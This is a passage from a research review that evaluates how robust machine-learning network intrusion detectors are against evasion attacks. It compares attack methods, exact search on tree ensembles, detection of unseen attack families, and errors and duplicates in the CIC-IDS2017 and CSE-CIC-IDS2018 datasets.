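By the same logic, an attack that changes both benign and malicious inputs to cause errors should bring accuracy to zero when its budget is unlimited. If accuracy settles near 50%, the detector still labels about half of the inputs correctly, so this is not the worst possible result, even if it matches random guessing.

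For network traffic, the check can fail when some features are fixed. Suppose a detector flags every flow with a certain initial window size, and the attack is not allowed to change that feature. The detector will still flag such a flow however much the other features change. In the earlier notation, d(x) is infinite for that flow, so the worst-case FNR levels off below 100%. Limits on each feature's range could have the same effect.

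A plateau in the false negative rate (FNR) can mean either that the remaining flows can't evade detection or that the attack has stopped finding evasions that exist. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, FGSM and BIM levelled off at an FNR of about 40%. The customized perturbation reached 90% under the same rules, so FGSM and BIM had missed evasions that were possible. It then levelled off too, between ε = 0.030 and 0.040, and it isn't clear whether a better attack could have hidden the remaining 10% of malicious flows.

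Researchers could run this check in two ways. They could let the attack change every feature without a budget and confirm that it always succeeds. This tests the attack's code but not the detector's robustness under realistic rules. They could also leave the fixed features unchanged and copy the changeable values from real benign flows into each malicious one. If some of those combinations are valid and evade detection while the attack fails even with an unlimited budget, the attack is too weak. Copying an average benign flow, as Atif and Ali's largest perturbation did, is a weaker test.

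### Exact search for tree ensembles

The attacks described so far can find an evasion but can't prove that none exists. An exact search can do both for tree ensembles. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so the thresholds divide the feasible set into a finite number of cells, each with a single score. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) turns this search into a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can rule out large groups of cells without checking them one by one.

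In outline, the program requires the following:

- For each threshold, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records which side of it the altered value falls on.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, the endpoint that is consistent with those variables.
- The active leaves together give a score below the detection threshold.
- The altered flow stays within the budget and obeys the constraints.

The exact search can find combinations that simpler attacks miss because it considers changes together. Suppose a tree lowers the malicious score only for flows that have at most 12 forward packets and last more than 3 seconds. If a flow has 14 forward packets and lasts 2 seconds, changing either feature alone does not change the score, so an attack that changes one feature at a time and keeps only improvements rejects both changes.

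Zaro ran this search on both tree ensembles, with up to 200 flows per attack family and seed. It kept packet counts whole and each minimum, mean and maximum in order. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the flow is certified, meaning that no permitted change can hide it. If the solver finds a solution, running the real detector on it confirms whether it evades. Some flows stay undecided because the solver runs out of time or its solution fails that test. The worst-case FNR therefore has limits on both sides:

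share with a confirmed evasion ≤ worst-case FNR ≤ 1 − share certified

The table gives the corresponding limits on the detection rate.

| Detector | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% (rounded) | 99.3% to 99.7% |

Across all runs, the solver found 55 confirmed evasions and left 49 flows undecided. A certificate is a much stronger result than a failed attack, because no number of queries could produce an evasion for a certified flow under the same rules. Certificates also hold under stricter rules. The search did not enforce arithmetic identities, but doing so would only remove candidates.

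At ε = 0.2, a simpler search that tries values near the trees' thresholds left XGBoost with a detection rate of 99.7%. That is about three flows per seed below the certified minimum, which rounds to 100.0%. No attack should push detection below that minimum, so the two tests can't have covered exactly the same flows and changes. The exact search may have left out flows that XGBoost already missed, or the simpler search may have slightly exceeded the budget when it rounded whole-number features.

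Some figures described as certified are not limits of this kind. Raj and colleagues list CLEVER scores among their certified robustness metrics, but CLEVER normally estimates how large a change a neural network can withstand, without guaranteeing it. Their formula instead averages the distance between pairs of samples from the same class. It doesn't include the detector, so every detector gets the same score, and the score can't show how close any sample is to a decision boundary.

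### Why another random forest collapsed

Raj and colleagues found the opposite of Zaro's result. Their random forest had an accuracy of 99.98% on unaltered traffic and 26.8% under FGSM at ε = 0.01. They conclude that the trees' sharp thresholds make random forests brittle, and they recommend neural networks instead. Sharp thresholds alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, because Zaro's forest has the same kind of thresholds, yet almost none of its detections can be reversed at ε = 0.2. Zaro also found a detection rate of 99.8% at budgets up to 0.2 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

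The experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Zaro | Raj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable features | 42 of 82 | All 30 |
| Flow identifier, ports and timestamp | Removed before training | Used by the detector and open to change |
| Unit of ε | Standard deviations of a logarithm | Standard deviations of the raw value |
| Flows altered | Malicious only | Benign and malicious |
| Measure | Detection rate at an FPR of about 1% | Accuracy over 12 labels |
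| Attacks on the forest | Transferred, query, threshold-based and exact | Transferred from a neural network |
| Data | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | ACI-IoT-2023, traffic from connected devices |

Neither study tested which difference matters, so any explanation is an inference. The most plausible is that Raj and colleagues' forest relied on features that identify the recording rather than the attack. In a staged dataset, each attack runs at known times between known machines. A forest could reach 99.98% by learning narrow ranges of timestamps, ports and flow identifiers, and a small shift would move a flow out of those ranges.

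A budget of 0.01 could be enough. If port numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 65,535, 1% of a standard deviation would be about 189, enough to turn port 80 into port 269. If traffic were spread evenly over five days, the same 1% would be 21 minutes. If each of the 1.23 million flows had its own identifier code, it would be about 3,600 places in the list of codes. Common software assigns such codes in alphabetical order, so this shift could make a flow appear to come from a different machine.

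Three further results fit this explanation. The neural network that FGSM was designed for lost only 3.6 points at ε = 0.01, but the forest lost 73 on the same altered flows. Increasing the budget tenfold made almost no difference to the forest, as expected if the smallest shift had already moved most flows out of their ranges. Raj and colleagues also rate the forest unsuitable under distribution shift, which they tested partly by adding random noise. If noise of the same size causes a similar drop, the direction of the attack does not matter.

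The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the conflict. Accuracy over 12 labels counts a port scan labelled as a flood as an error, so the forest could in principle have kept raising alarms while naming the wrong attack. But 26.9% of the test flows are benign, so a detector that labelled everything benign would have a weighted F1 score of 0.114. The forest's score at ε = 0.01 was 0.116, so it probably labelled nearly everything benign, for an FNR close to 100%. However, Raj and colleagues write that the forest's classification of benign traffic also failed, which doesn't fit this explanation. A table of predicted against true labels under attack would show whether the forest labelled most attacks benign.

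Other studies support the idea that it matters which features an attack can change. Rajhans and Khawarey let every feature change, and their random forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell to near zero at budgets above 0.167 standard deviations. *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (Heydari and Nyarko, 2025) used the same dataset and ran PGD for 150 steps, with budgets set as a fraction of each feature's range.

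| Budget | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| 1% of range | 70% | 50% |
| 5% of range | 49% | 48% |
| 10% of range | 47% | 47% |
| 15% of range | 46% | 47% |

Measured in standard deviations, their smallest budget allows at least twice as much change as Raj and colleagues' ε = 0.01, because a standard deviation is never more than half the range. Yet their forest lost 17 points at that budget, compared with 73 for Raj and colleagues' forest. This is more evidence against a general rule about random forests.

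Heydari and Nyarko conclude that the forest was somewhat more robust than the neural network at small budgets. That comparison may favour the forest, because PGD needs a gradient, which a forest doesn't provide, and they don't specify which model supplied it. If it was the neural network, the network faced a white-box attack and the forest only a transferred one. Accuracy levelled off near 47% for both models, well above the zero that a successful attack on both classes could reach, so a stronger attack might have lowered either model's accuracy further.

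The restriction on features can't fully explain Zaro's result, because the convolutional network collapsed at ε = 0.5 under the same restriction. The forest may depend more on the fixed features. Retraining Raj and colleagues' forest without identifiers, ports and timestamps would help to resolve the conflict, as would repeating Zaro's attacks with the reply and flag features free to change.

### Probabilistic robustness

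The worst-case FNR counts a flow as evadable even if only one permitted change in a billion hides it. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how often a random change leaves the label correct. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* defines it for an input x with true label y as

PR(x, ε) = probability that the detector labels x + δ as y

where δ is a random change of size at most ε. If 1% of the permitted changes hide a malicious flow and all are equally likely, its probabilistic robustness is 99%. An attacker who can find one of those changes still succeeds every time.

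Zaro's random-sign test is a rough measure of this kind, although it samples only changes in which every feature moves by the full budget. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network kept the correct label for 96.7% of malicious flows under random signs and 18.7% under the query attack. The random-sign result is a better guide to how the network handles accidental variation, while the query-attack result is a better guide to how it handles an opponent who can query it.

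Probabilistic robustness doesn't have to fall as the budget grows. Suppose an attacker can change one feature, and the flow evades detection only if the change is between +0.01 and +0.02. With a budget of 0.02, a change drawn uniformly from −0.02 to +0.02 evades detection 25% of the time. With a budget of 0.1, the share drops to 5%, because all of the added changes fail. The worst-case result is the same, since both budgets include a successful change. A falling error curve is therefore a sign of a weak search when researchers are estimating the worst case, but it can be correct when they are averaging over random changes.

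The result also depends on how researchers choose the random changes. Sampling each feature's change uniformly from the permitted range gives a different result from moving every feature to the edge of that range, and neither necessarily resembles the delays and lost packets of a real network. Random sampling also can't rule out rare evasions. If none of 10,000 independent random changes hides a flow, the share of changes that would hide it could still be as high as 0.03% (the 95% upper confidence limit), and an attacker with access to the gradient might find such a change in a few steps.

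The measure can describe the stability of an evasion as well as a detector's. The researchers look for an altered flow surrounded by other altered flows that the detector also misclassifies. They call the radius of this region k, and a larger k means that the evasion can survive a larger disturbance. They use k to build universal perturbations, reasoning that a change that works throughout a wide region should work for many flows. A stable evasion would also be useful to an attacker whose packets may arrive late or need resending.

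Their method estimates k by following the gradient from the altered flow until the detector's label becomes correct again. This distance can't be shorter than the distance to the nearest correctly labelled point, but it can be longer if a closer one lies in another direction. The estimated k may therefore be too large, and the region the researchers call "misclassification-guaranteed" may contain flows that the detector would catch. Testing random points inside the region would give a rough idea of how many.

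## What robustness within a budget does not show

A certificate for a tree ensemble proves that no permitted change will hide a particular known malicious flow, but not that the detector will catch kinds of attack it has never seen, often called zero-day attacks. Labelled examples of new attacks are scarce by definition, so some researchers create substitutes by altering or blending known attacks. Zaro was going to use such substitutes too, and left real attack families out of training only to check that the substitutes behaved like new attacks. The substitutes did not behave like new attacks, and the check became the main experiment.

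### Leaving out one attack family at a time

Zaro retrained each detector on benign traffic and five of the six attack families in the corrected CIC-IDS2017, reset its threshold for a target FPR of 1%, and measured how many flows from the sixth family it caught. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the robustness score, which is the lowest detection rate on altered flows from known families under any attack at ε ≤ 0.2.

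| Family left out | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
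| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Robustness score | | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

On average, the transformer missed about 5% of altered flows from known families but 77% of unaltered flows from an unseen family. In every seed, every detector caught a larger share of the altered flows from known families than of the unaltered flows from the unseen family.

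All four detectors caught distributed denial of service, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data. But the neural networks caught only about 4% of ordinary denial-of-service attacks when the training data included distributed ones instead.

Results for some attack families varied widely between seeds. The transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest detected 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two seeds but only 23% to 26% with the other three. A single run could have produced either the high or the low rate.

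Zaro draws no conclusions about botnet traffic or web attacks individually, because those test sets are small. The overall gap doesn't depend on them. It is 24 to 66 percentage points on the four large families alone, 15 to 57 points if every flow has equal weight, and 23 to 66 points if robustness is averaged over families, as unseen-family detection is.

The experiment gave similar results on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three detectors and three seeds. Robustness was 99.8% for the random forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the convolutional network, while average detection of unseen families was 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5% respectively. XGBoost caught almost all unseen password guessing on this dataset, compared with 4% on the other. The gap between robustness and detection of unseen families therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and subtracting a fixed number of points from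 a robustness score would not predict detection of new attacks.

Robustness might still help to rank detectors. Both tree ensembles did better than both neural networks on each measure, but robustness did not predict which detector in each pair would catch more unseen attacks. The tree ensembles tied at 99.7% robustness, yet the random forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as XGBoost. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse at detecting unseen attack families.

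The rank correlation over the four detectors was 0.60, where 1 means the same order on both measures. Five of the 24 possible orders would agree at least this well, so a result like this would occur by chance 21% of the time. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance 4% of the time (1 in 24). Four detectors are too few to show whether robustness predicts detection of new attacks.

### Why the tested region can miss a new family

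The robustness score covers only flows close to known malicious ones. In Zaro's experiment, an altered flow z must satisfy two conditions for some known malicious flow x:

- |s(z)ᵢ − s(x)ᵢ| ≤ ε for each of the 42 changeable features
- zᵢ = xᵢ for each of the 40 fixed features

The tested region consists of all flows that lie within ε of a known flow and match it exactly on every fixed feature, including the server's replies and the TCP flags. A flow from a new family that differs from every known flow by even one reply packet is outside this region, however large ε is.

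The changeable features alone could also rule it out. Suppose a known flood produces flows with 1,000 forward packets and a new scanning tool produces flows with two. If the packet count has the typical standard deviation on Zaro's logarithmic scale, about 3.2, the distance between them is

ln(1,001 / 3) / 3.2 ≈ 1.8

This is nine times the largest budget in the robustness score.

A detector that flagged only flows within the perturbation budget of a known attack would have perfect robustness, because it would catch every altered version the budget allows. But it would miss almost every attack from a new family. Robustness within a budget therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum detection rate for new attacks.

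Zaro's isolation forest, trained only on benign traffic, caught 61% of port scans. XGBoost caught 10% when port scans were missing from its training data. Many port scans are thus unusual enough to detect with these features, but training on the other five families did not enable XGBoost to do so. The isolation forest caught less than 2% of each of the other five families, so it is not a general solution.

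Larger alterations do not solve the problem either. Zaro also blended pairs of flows from different attack families, giving each flow between 30% and 70% of the weight. The detectors caught 94.8% (random forest), 93.4% (XGBoost), 90.8% (convolutional network) and 70.6% (transformer) of these blends. Blends can lie far from both original flows, but they always lie roughly between known families, and a new family may not.

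Zaro also retrained the tree ensembles to name the attack family and to raise an alarm when they were unsure that a flow was benign. XGBoost's average detection rate for unseen families rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, while the random forest's fell from 76.2% to 67.0%. Botnet traffic, with only 221 test flows per seed, accounted for 11.6 points of XGBoost's 12.5-point gain.

### Errors in the recordings

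These rates are reliable only if the flows labelled malicious contain attacks, and many in the original CIC-IDS2017 dataset do not. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced the problem to the program that built the flows and the method used to label them.

A TCP connection normally ends after each side sends a packet with a FIN flag, meaning it has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows, usually of two packets each, made up 25.9% of the dataset. An evasion test that includes them partly measures whether an attacker can hide the closing packets of a connection that has already finished.

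The dataset's creators assigned labels by address and time without checking what each connection contained, so they labelled connections as attacks even if the attacker never sent any data. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, relabelled these empty connections as "attempted" and counted them as benign in their tests. The table shows how this changed the results for a random forest.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | Detection, original | Detection, corrected |
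|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 45% | 99% |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 85% | 91% |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 11% | 67% |
| Slow denial of service (Slowhttptest) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 99% | 99% |
| Port scans | 158,842 | 159,023 | 99% | 97% |

(Detection here requires the correct class name, so confusing two types of attack counts as a miss.)

The forest's miss rate for botnet traffic fell from 55% to 1%, while overall accuracy stayed at 99%. The improvement came from relabelling failed connections, not from the forest becoming much better at finding the same botnet flows. Repairing the flows without relabelling them lowered botnet detection to 40%. Relabelling them is reasonable for a detector that judges each flow separately, although an operator might still want an alarm when an infected computer tries to contact its controller and fails.

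In the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic partly by its reset packets, which indicated failed connections. In the corrected data, the absence of resets became an important sign instead. Such a shortcut can also make a detector look robust, because an attack can't alter the reset pattern if the evasion test keeps TCP flags fixed, as Zaro's does. The detector could pass the test and still fail on a network where resets have a different pattern.

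*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, by Pekar and Jozsa (2024), compares the original data with two corrected releases and two versions they built. The later corrected release, CRiSIS-2022, labels about 64,000 of Thursday's flows as port scans. The earlier one, by Engelen and colleagues, did not identify these flows as attacks and lists 360,264 benign flows for that day. Scored against those labels, a detector that caught all these scans would have appeared to have an FPR of about 18%.

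Pekar and Jozsa trained a random forest on each version and concluded that it performed well despite the flawed data. They did not reproduce the large improvements reported with the two corrected releases. Their accuracy figures support this, since Tuesday's accuracy rose only from 99.3% to 100.0%. But the detection rate for that day rose from 77.2% to at least 99.9%. Malicious flows made up only 3.1% of Tuesday's original flows, so missing 23% of them lowered accuracy by just 0.7 points.

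The newer CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has similar problems. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) report previously undocumented errors in how the creators of both datasets ran attacks, calculated features and assigned labels. They argue that these errors cast doubt on many published results. According to *CSE-CIC-IDS2018*, a guide to the dataset by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, simulation artefacts make some attacks artificially easy to detect. Other datasets have problems too. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven highly cited datasets by hand and identified six kinds of design problem.

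### Copies and sessions on both sides of a split

A test set can repeat the training set even when its labels are correct. A port scanner sends thousands of nearly identical probes, many of which produce the same feature vector. Engelen and colleagues' corrected data contain 159,023 port-scan flows. Zaro removed duplicates from a later release and was left with 7,695. The releases differ somewhat, but about 95% of the port-scan flows were evidently copies.

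Suppose a flow appears k times and a random split sends each copy to the training set with probability 0.7. The probability that a copy in the test set has at least one twin in the training set is

1 − 0.3^(k − 1)

If 70% of a dataset is randomly assigned to training and the rest to testing, a test flow that appears twice in the dataset has a 70% chance of having an identical copy in the training set. For a flow that appears five times, the chance is over 99%. A detector could label such flows correctly by memorising them. Keeping the copies lets memorisation count as detection, but removing them changes the mix of flows, because they may be genuine traffic.

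A paper's sample sizes can show whether its authors removed duplicate flows. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, write that they removed duplicates from the original CIC-IDS2017. Their training, validation and test sets total 2,827,876 flows, only 2,867 fewer than the 2,830,743 labelled flows that Pekar and Jozsa counted in that release. This suggests that almost all of the duplicates remained. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's finding that a random forest was stable under every attack may therefore be partly due to test flows that were also in its training set.

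Removing exact copies still leaves flows from the same attack session that differ by a few milliseconds or bytes. Zaro's split by time, which keeps the latest flows for testing, reduces this overlap. For the convolutional network, it lowered robustness by more than it lowered detection of unaltered flows. (These robustness scores leave out the search designed for trees, which Zaro did not repeat on the split by time.)

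| Detector | Robustness, random split | Robustness, split by time | Unseen families, random split | Unseen families, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 98.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 98.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 80.3% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

The convolutional network's miss rate under attack more than doubled, from 9.1% to 19.7%. About 4 points of the new rate come from later flows that it missed even without an attack. Using the earlier formula for converting between the two rates, its attack success rate rose from about 9% to about 17%. (This is approximate because the query attack used a smaller sample with a different mix of families.)

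Even these results are probably optimistic, because the FPR had drifted above its 1% target and raising the thresholds to correct this would lower detection further. The training and test flows may also come from the same run of the same tool, split at the dividing time. Keeping each session entirely in either the training or the test set would be a stricter test, which Zaro leaves for future work.

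### Another network

A detector may also have to work on a network other than the one it was trained on. Atif and Ali tested this separately from evasion, using versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that share the same flow features. Half of the flows in each test were malicious. The table shows the detection rate followed by the FPR, with some values calculated from their published scores.

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
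|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, unaltered | 99.9%, 0.6% | 99.6%, 0.8% |
| UNSW-NB15, malicious flows moved 20% towards the average benign flow | 45.1%, 0.6% | 94.5%, 0.8% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 87.1%, 27.5% | 87.1%, 77.6% |
| Trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 3.9%, 2.9% | 3.2%, 2.3% |

RoBERTa, the language model, resisted the evasion attack much better than XGBoost, but XGBoost did better when the detectors were trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both caught 87.1% of the malicious flows in that test, but RoBERTa also flagged more than three-quarters of the benign ones. Its F1 score was 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.67 from flagging every flow. When the datasets were swapped, both detectors flagged malicious flows hardly more often than benign ones.

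Atif and Ali conclude that operators should choose a detector according to the threat they expect. That is sensible, but their particular recommendations are less certain because they trained RoBERTa only once for each condition, and their evasion attack moves every flow towards the same point without searching for weaknesses in the detector. An attack designed against RoBERTa might do much more damage.

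The comparison between networks also depends on the threshold. An operator who installed RoBERTa and saw a 78% FPR would presumably raise the threshold. Resetting both detectors to a 1% FPR on benign traffic from the new network would show what share of attacks each could still detect.

XGBoost's good result in one direction may overstate how well it works on a new network. Atif and Ali tried three feature sets, removing features that might identify the recording equipment rather than the attack. The F1 score on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 0.05 with 36 features, 0.03 with 32 and 0.81 with 29, while on the original network it stayed at about 0.997. They kept the 29-feature set because it worked best on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so the 0.81 does not come from an independent test. With the same features, the F1 score was 0.07 when the training and test networks were swapped.

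Interpreting an evasion test on a second network requires knowing the detection rate on that network before the attack. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi report that adversarial examples transferred poorly from CIC-IDS2017 to one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The detectors may have resisted the attack, but an attack can also add few misses because a detector already misses most unaltered malicious traffic. When Atif and Ali moved XGBoost from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to UNSW-NB15, it missed 96% of malicious flows, so even a perfect evasion attack could have raised its FNR by only 4 percentage points.
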